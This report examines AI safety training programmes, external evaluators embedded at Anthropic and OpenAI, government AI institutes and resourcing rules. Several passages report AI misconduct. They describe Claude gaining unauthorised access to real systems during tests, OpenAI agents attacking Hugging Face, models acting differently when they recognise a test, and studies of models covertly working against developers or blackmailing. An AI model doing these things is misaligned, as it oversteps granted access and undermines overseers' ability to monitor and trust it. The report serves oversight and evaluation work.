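Long experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A company that replaced a departing expert with a recent graduate could therefore catch far fewer errors with the same number of reviewers, although even the experts missed more than half.

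Selection may explain part of such differences. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The academy selects its cadets carefully as well as training them. The cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice, which matters because a reviewer who distrusts everything creates needless work.

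Changing the tool may improve decisions more than changing the person who uses it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two AI aids for people who had to pick the law that applied when reporting illegal online content. A conventional aid recommended an answer and explained it, while an "evaluative" aid was designed to help people weigh the options themselves. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly in 46% of trials with the conventional aid and 74% with the evaluative aid (150 trials each).

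People check less carefully when checking takes even a little extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An employer that lets reviewers approve an agent's action with one click but requires them to write a paragraph to reject it makes errors harder to catch, even for well-trained reviewers.

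## Programmes that train AI safety researchers

Fellowships are the usual way into AI safety research. They pay people to spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Many people take a shorter course first. These programmes produce far more junior researchers than AI safety organisations seem able to hire, yet those organisations struggle to fill senior posts. It is unknown how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

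*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the programmes by how much preparation they expect. Beginners can join a reading group or a hackathon. Introductory courses, such as those of the non-profit BlueDot Impact, come next, followed by first research projects and technical courses such as ARENA. Competitive fellowships, including MATS and those run by Anthropic and OpenAI, expect the most preparation. The ranking is rough, and people don't always follow it in order. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 course came to it from AI safety work or a fellowship.

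### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a non-profit that runs its fellowship mainly in Berkeley and London. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, calls the fellowship the largest in AI safety research. In 2026, MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, according to an analysis of the programme's selection (MATS, 2026). A language model screened and scored the applications. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35%, and soft skills such as communication 15%. About 600 applicants went through to the mentors, who ranked those they wanted to work with. Around 120 received offers, or one in 18 of all applicants and one in five of those the mentors considered.

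The analysis also checked whether applications predicted how well fellows later did. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of fellows' work. The test may still be useful, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, most of whom had scored well. If a test correlated at 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admitted the top 5.5% of scorers, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.16.

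Application materials together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three MATS cohorts. The ratings are imperfect, since they mostly reflect one overall impression of each fellow. Even so, MATS probably rejects many applicants who would have done as well as those it accepts.

Each fellow has a research manager and joins a "stream" led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI. With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, the programme offers closer supervision than most employers could.

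The winter 2027 MATS programme lasts 12 weeks. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for compute. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding and mentoring, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed.

Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 for the 2026 programmes, up from $35,000 for summer 2025. The current cost may be higher, since MATS lists on its website a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute for the winter cohort. These total $43,200 before housing, food and staff, though not every fellow will use the full compute budget.

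MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 215 publications. It says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The chief executive of Apollo Research, an external evaluator, told Kidd's team that the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

### Courses and company fellowships

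| Programme | Length | Intake | Support | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants | Stipend, compute, housing, food, travel | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security |
| ARENA | 5 weeks, the first optional | 27 starters from 571 applicants | Teaching and accommodation | Higher self-rated skills |
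| BlueDot Impact's AGI strategy course | 30 hours | More than 10,000 people trained across all BlueDot courses | Free course | Some BlueDot alumni work at AI companies and government institutes |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Stipend, about $15,000 a month for compute | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | First cohort | Stipend, compute, workspace | Ends in February 2027 |

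ARENA teaches the engineering skills that a MATS fellow might need on the first day. Participants in London build a small language model, study what happens inside it, train models with reinforcement learning, and design tests for dangerous abilities. Their average self-rating for skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. They estimated that learning the whole course alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. One said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. These results are self-reported, and ARENA did not compare participants with similar people who studied alone.

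BlueDot's course gives people enough background to decide whether the field suits them. Almost half the rejection letters examined in the forum post on rejections also mention BlueDot, usually as a suggested next step. This can frustrate applicants who have already taken BlueDot's courses and still can't get a fellowship.

The company fellowships are closer to recruitment. Anthropic says more than 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. At that rate, 200 fellows would have supplied about 70 people, whereas McAleese estimated that Anthropic had only 40 full-time technical safety staff in 2025. More than 65% of fellows have also published work from the programme, and one fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks became a key part of the company's safeguards.

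OpenAI (2026) aims its fellowship at outside researchers, who get mentors and credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. They can produce a paper or a test that other organisations can use, but they will learn less about how OpenAI builds and runs its safeguards than they would with that access.

### Does the field lack people?

According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Weronika Żurek, who reviewed AI safety hiring on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That percentage exaggerates the competition, because one person may apply to ten programmes and count as ten applicants. But there is clearly no general shortage of people who want to do AI safety research.

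Openings for beginners are scarce. Of the 69 vacancies in the *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers and about 32 (46%) had an explicitly senior title. The snapshot covers only eight organisations, so it doesn't show how many openings there are for each fellow.

It is fairer to compare the number of fellows with a rough estimate of yearly hiring. Suppose there were 1,200 technical safety researchers in 2025, the top of the range suggested by McAleese's critic, and their number grew by 50% in a year. That would create 600 new posts, or one for every three or four fellows. Some fellows will not need a new post because they will return to university, start organisations, join another fellowship or replace people who leave. Even under these generous assumptions, many fellows will not find a permanent research job soon.

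Employers describe a different shortage. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that technical organisations lacked senior people who could set a research direction and supervise others. Policy employers wanted people who understood AI and had also worked in government. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found a similar demand for engineers, researchers, policy staff and communicators who could lead projects with little help.

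MATS and BlueDot train people for the field, so they have an interest in finding needs that training could meet. But the main need they found was for senior researchers, and neither can produce one by training a recent graduate for three months.

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes research managers, executives and founders in its list. Research managers help researchers plan and finish their work, and don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well, but most people drawn to AI safety want to do research. Security specialists are scarce too, and few programmes train them. MATS now has tracks for systems security, policy and founding new organisations, although most training still prepares people for research.

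### Why senior posts stay empty while juniors queue

A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so unfilled senior posts also limit how many juniors an organisation can take on. For example, an organisation with money for ten senior researchers, each able to supervise two juniors, could take on 20 juniors. If it fills only seven of the senior posts, it has room for 14, however many good juniors apply. Fewer people then gain the experience to become senior researchers later.

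Organisations with little time for supervision can't take on someone who needs a lot of it. Employers told MATS that they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from someone whose judgement they knew. A fellowship helps because a mentor can watch a person work for months. It also makes getting hired harder for equally capable people who never got a place.

Some skills can be learned only on the job. At frontier companies, engineers who put a safety idea into a product must reduce the model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. They work in very large codebases that outsiders can't see, so the companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers. Policy staff also need experience, because reading about a legislature doesn't teach them whom to call before a vote.

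Employers also want "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question, keep the project to a manageable size and drop it if it isn't working. Some told MATS that three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could do this independently or had just worked well under close supervision. Others preferred four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. Employers can use a short trial to judge whether someone fits into a team, but they will rarely learn from it whether that person can run a project alone.

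AI is making it harder for junior engineers to get hired. Employers said in interviews that experienced engineers could recognise and correct badly designed AI-written code, while beginners often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. AI agents have improved a great deal since those interviews, so the change may come sooner. A company that stops hiring juniors will later have fewer people with the experience to check what the agents produce.

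Higher pay draws experienced people to the largest companies. BlueDot says the organisations it interviewed mostly have fewer than 50 staff and can't match big technology companies' salaries. Fellowship pay also varies. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of that programme's terms, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. That is 2.6 times MATS's monthly stipend, although MATS also provides housing and food. Governments are less free than companies to raise salaries, and some of their posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

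Employers may also be overlooking experienced people. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most non-research roles in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. A reader who ran a career course was surprised to hear of a shortage, because the course attracted many accomplished people interested in the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety their most complicated career change.

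The reader's experience suggests that part of the shortage is a failure to match people with jobs. Organisations have reason to be cautious, since someone who doesn't care about AI risk may drift towards easier or better-paid work. But an employer can teach an experienced head of operations the basics of AI safety far faster than it can teach a newcomer to run a department. Senior research posts are harder to fill this way, because few people outside the field have done AI safety research.

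Some large organisations told MATS that they had capacity for more staff but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. More strong applicants would not increase hiring on those teams.

### Do the programmes work?

MATS's 75% placement figure shows that most alumni stay in the field, but not that the programme put them there. A fellowship that accepts one applicant in 18 selects motivated and able people, many of whom would have found a job without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* makes this point about the programmes generally. A programme may help someone get a suitable job sooner, or attract someone who would never have joined the field. Both are valuable, but a placement rate counts both the same way.

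The difference matters to the programme's funders. The table uses MATS's placement rate, Kidd's figure of $40,800 per fellow, and three invented figures for how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

| Would have entered the field anyway | Extra people in the field per 100 fellows | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | $82,000 |
| 50% | 25 | $163,000 |
| 65% | 10 | $408,000 |

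Even these costs hold only if fellows who get jobs don't take them from other people. If a shortage of supervisors limits the number of junior posts, the programme may only put a slightly better candidate in each one. Alumni who start organisations or learn to supervise others do more for the field, because they create posts for other people.

Placement rates can easily mislead, as ARENA's figures show. By the end of its summer 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted directly from attending.

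Surveys of alumni have a further bias. MATS received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, about 28% of the 446 alumni Kidd reported around that time, and it warns that successful and engaged people were more likely to answer. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making good candidates visible to employers, which is useful when references count for so much, rather than from making them better at research.

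In an earlier MATS survey of its alumni, 78% of respondents said a publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and alumni who enjoyed a free fellowship may overstate its effect. Many of the papers still plausibly depended on the programme, since it gave fellows a mentor, a topic and compute that they would have struggled to find elsewhere.

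MATS could use data it already collects to compare the careers of people on its waiting list with those of the last people it admitted, two years later. This would be much more informative than another alumni survey. About 63 people were on the waiting list for summer 2026, and they were probably similar to the last people admitted, because applications predict performance poorly. Detecting a difference between 75% and 60% of people working in the field would take about 150 people in each group, which two or three cohorts could provide. Some people on the waiting list would join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure the effect of MATS rather than of fellowships in general.

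### Supplying the frontier companies

One objection to these programmes is that they train staff for the companies whose products create the risk. Charitable donors pay for much of the training. Frontier companies can then hire the best graduates by offering higher salaries, and the skills transfer easily to making models more capable. ARENA acknowledges that its lessons also suit general AI development, and it tries to select people who are likely to pursue AI safety.

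The companies' own fellowships may improve their reputations as well. OpenAI announced its programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The timing may be a coincidence, since a fellowship with mentors, funding and office space takes time to arrange. Either way, outsiders paid for five months do not replace permanent staff who can test a model before launch.

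Defenders reply that frontier companies will build these models anyway and need good people to make them safer. Developing some safeguards requires access to the models and the systems around them. Fellows' work can also help people outside the company. Anthropic's fellows released free tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer, and tested 16 models from several developers for harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

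Few alumni seem to move directly into making AI more capable. In the earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 1.4% of respondents said they worked on capabilities. However, fewer than half of alumni responded, and those who had made that move may have been less willing to say so. If 10% of non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

The reply is strongest for safety jobs that exist only inside a frontier company. It is weaker when a company hires someone who would otherwise have joined an external evaluator or a government institute, because the company's new safety researcher is one fewer person scrutinising its models from outside. Both kinds of job count equally as successes in MATS's 75% figure. Publishing alumni numbers by employer and type of work, two and five years after each cohort, would show donors how often companies make the second kind of hire.

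## Government institutes and external evaluators

Some people who check frontier models work for governments or independent evaluators rather than for the developers. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has about 35 employees. Six of them now work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to let METR and three other organisations examine some of its models and training from within. More reviewers would let these groups cover more models, but in 2026 their conclusions depended at least as much on what developers let them see and publish as on how many reviewers they had.

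### Three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It started in 2023 with £100 million and had about 100 technical staff by 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the federal standards agency and has had much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

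The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, employed more than 125 people in 2025. Many promote the use of AI or oversee other parts of the EU's AI Act, so fewer are available to examine frontier models. This figure predates August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
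| Pay | Up to about £145,000 for researchers (2025 advertisements) | General federal scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 | Fixed EU pay scales |
| Access to unreleased models | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | Commission can demand documents and access to models on the EU market |
| Response to a bad result | Advises the developer and ministers | Advises the developer and other agencies | Commission can order fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |

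Voluntary access has still led to a good deal of testing. The UK and US institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and the UK institute had examined more than 30 models by the end of 2025. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch.

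CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it evaluated in September 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* has since reported that Chris Fall would be CAISI's new director.

Testing a model's hacking ability is risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the UK institute reported an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic examined four other incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Testing teams therefore need people who can run a secure test environment as well as people who can write hard questions.

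The EU has the strongest powers, but it needs people to use them. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This would help a small office, but many qualified experts already work for AI companies or for the evaluators those companies use.

### Working inside the developers

External evaluators used to do most of their testing shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants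 to work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

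Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

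A month later, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower and vary by evaluator.

| Evaluator and host | People and time | Subject | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with continuing access | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in set categories; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Redactions of confidential information; restrictions on using staff conversations |
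| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Publishes some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

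Apollo's team will examine training, test results and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and plans two public reports, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

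Transluce, a non-profit research lab, faces tighter restrictions in one respect. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish which requests it made and which ones OpenAI refused.

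Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI non-profit's board, the committee that has formally asked for two launch delays. The committee has power over releases, and the findings will give it some evidence that did not come from OpenAI's managers. The arrangement will be less useful if the committee has nobody with time to study them.

Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

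### What a few reviewers could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a small group's conclusions depend on access. In October 2026, three METR staff assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the risk report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight, and they did it without the access that Anthropic announced that month.

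Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

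Three people could therefore test a document's reasoning and notice where it claimed too much. But even thirty people could not establish from the document alone whether it left out important incidents or whether Anthropic's staff had interpreted the underlying records correctly.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. For an earlier review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents in addition to a report, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

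METR learned more from a longer project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

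METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

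This access also let METR disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less evidence for that judgement.

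METR still could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how confident METR is, but they have to trust its interpretation of evidence they can't examine. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers could interpret much of that evidence in several plausible ways, so more staff would not necessarily have settled what it meant.

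An outside review can also help by making a company look through its own records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for hacking incidents and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. A person reading those 9.2 million at five minutes each would need about 450 working years. External evaluators can't do this by hand either, so they need their own compute and search tools, or some way to check the developer's.

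### Is METR too small?

The blogger SE Gyges thinks METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, citing what METR has told the press, and doubts that more than a small fraction work directly on evaluations. Anthropic has thousands of employees. Thirty-five people clearly can't follow everything that matters at several frontier companies, though comparing headcounts exaggerates the problem because a reviewer doesn't need to watch every salesperson or accountant.

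METR completed about one project a month in 2026 through early November, but it had to spread its staff thinly. It published eight reviews and evaluations of models or safety systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and completed its study of Anthropic's research and a risk assessment covering four companies. The projects varied greatly in depth. For one of them, METR and Redwood Research each supplied one employee to test OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks.

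Money is probably not METR's main constraint. In August it announced that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. If an employee costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover its present staff for about five years, though compute and growth would use it up sooner. Between March and June it also hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

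Some of those recruits have to be security specialists, who are scarce throughout the field, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Gyges considers independence a bigger problem than staff numbers. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

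These ties make Anthropic's comparison of the arrangement to bank examination hard to accept, because examiners work for a government and a bank can't tell a government to leave. The ties don't show that METR has softened its findings, and its October criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it hasn't. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it had given up its veto over publication. That answers part of the complaint, but the access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

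### An illustration: reviewer-months

A calculation with invented workloads shows how quickly the need for reviewers could grow. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 6.4 reviewer-months, where a reviewer-month is one reviewer working full time for a month. The calculation therefore assumes that a serious review of one major release takes six reviewer-months. It also assumes that each reviewer can spend eight months a year on reviews, after holidays, training and building new tests.

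The number of reviewers needed is then the number of developers, times releases per developer, times six, divided by eight. The last column adds a permanent six-person team at each developer, the same size as METR's team at Anthropic.

| Developers | Major releases per developer a year | Reviewer-months for releases | Reviewers needed for releases | Reviewers needed with permanent teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
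| 3 | 2 | 36 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 | 4 | 144 | 18 | 54 |
| 6 | 8 | 288 | 36 | 72 |

If 20 of METR's 35 employees could do this work, they would supply 160 reviewer-months a year. That would be barely enough to cover six developers with four releases each, and would leave almost no time for incidents or continuing access. Permanent teams at all six developers would raise the number of reviewers needed to 54, more than METR's entire staff.

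The UK institute seems better placed, since a third of its roughly 100 technical staff would supply about 264 reviewer-months. But that would take those staff away from other research, and the institute would still need each developer's permission.

Annual totals also don't show how many people are needed in the busiest months. If a developer allows one month for a review, a review that takes six person-months of work needs six people at once. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models within a month, so separate reviews of all three would have needed 18 people.

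The estimate could be too high, since related models can share tests and a permanent team would do some of the release reviews itself. It could also be far too low, since Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will use up to 24 reviewer-months on a single developer. If each release took that much work, six developers with four releases each would need 72 reviewers, not counting permanent teams.

### Competing with the companies under review

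These posts require people who can run experiments on large models and recognise when a good test result is misleading, and frontier developers want to hire the same people. Governments struggle to match developers' pay. The $3,850 a week listed for Anthropic's fellows, who are still training as researchers, would come to about $200,000 over a full year. This is more than the top of the general US federal scale in 2025, and probably more than the UK institute offered its most senior researchers.

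A departure also reduces a team's capacity for longer than the post is vacant, because the replacement needs training. If a team of 12 loses three people a year, and each replacement takes six months to find and train, the team loses an eighth of its capacity.

A developer may even try to buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. He compares Goodfire's work at OpenAI to a contractor's. OpenAI's engineers may benefit a great deal, but the public gets less independent scrutiny from a group whose main audience is the company.

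The prospect of a job at a developer can influence even reviewers who stay where they are, because it gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a required wait before moving between two roles. A long wait protects a review's independence but makes the evaluator's job less attractive, because it closes off some of the best-paid work in the field.

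Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another organisation, ease the shortage of knowledge more than the shortage of people. METR's staff can learn how Anthropic's systems work without leaving METR and use that knowledge in later reviews. They will also get to know the company's managers, who may want to recruit them. An engineer on loan from a developer to a government institute could teach its staff a lot, but should not review a model from the company they will return to.

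Higher pay would help public bodies keep staff, and the sums are small by the industry's standards. Paying 50 reviewers $200,000 more each would cost $10 million a year, as much as Congress allowed the US institute for all of 2024. A developer could easily outbid that. Higher pay would increase the total supply of staff only if it attracted qualified people from outside the field, such as security engineers, auditors or academics. Otherwise, evaluators would mostly recruit from one another. Demand is also likely to rise, because AI companies made a voluntary pledge in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

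Shared testing makes better use of the people already available. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a single exercise that assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company supplied its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR can repeat the exercise at intervals, without waiting for each model release. It has also released its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it.

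Sharing tests could save reviewers a lot of time. In the example with six developers and four releases each, suppose that building tests takes up half of every review, and that all the reviewers could share one set. Building the set would take three reviewer-months and applying it would take 72, for a total of 75 instead of 144. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

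Real savings would be smaller, because new abilities need new tests and each company's systems differ. Reviewers who share tests also share blind spots, so they would have to spend some of the time saved on tests they design separately.

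## Rules and proposals for resourcing safety work

The main AI rules in Europe and the United States do not specify how many safety staff developers must employ. They call for "appropriate" resources, training or a team, and mostly leave companies to decide how much is enough. Researchers and executives have proposed firmer standards, such as a fixed share of research spending or a compulsory wait before a company deploys a powerful new model. Regulators could check these more easily, but a company could still formally meet most of them without improving its safety work.

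| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Does it set a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Developers that sign it | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute for managing serious risks | No headcount; 20 business days as an example of enough testing time |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (amended July 2026) | Organisations that supply AI systems or use them at work | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | No |
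| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Human overseers with competence, training and authority | Two people, for one kind of system |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models, with most duties for the largest | A published safety framework, including internal governance | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Dates only |

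### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply in other ways, and the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations worldwide.

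Companies that sign the chapter promise that their management will oversee the resources given to people who handle systemic risks. These resources include staff, money, information and compute. They must be "appropriate", which the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. A regulator who thinks a team is too small must therefore show that it can't do its job, which is harder than showing that it has fewer people than a fixed minimum.

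An appendix on testing sets more specific requirements. Test teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. Teams must also get adequate staffing, compute and engineering support. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, whereas OpenAI's testers reportedly had "just days" in April 2025. The 20 days are only an example, so a company that took five would not automatically break its promise, but it would have to explain why five were enough.

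Incident-reporting deadlines also increase staffing needs. A company must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It needs investigators on call at weekends to meet the two-day limit reliably.

The code also partly protects independence. A company can meet the commitment on responsibilities by following a set of steps, one of which is to have at least one executive monitor systemic risk without also running research or products. OpenAI, which signed the code, put safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026. That vice-president could not be the executive this step requires, but OpenAI could give the role to someone else at executive level or meet the commitment another way.

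The provisions on outside testing are weaker. A developer may rely on an external evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate. If the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty.

xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, while its AI safety team reportedly had two or three people. Meta refused to sign the code. xAI's signature did not guarantee that it had the staff to keep its promises, and the Commission had no power to check at the time.

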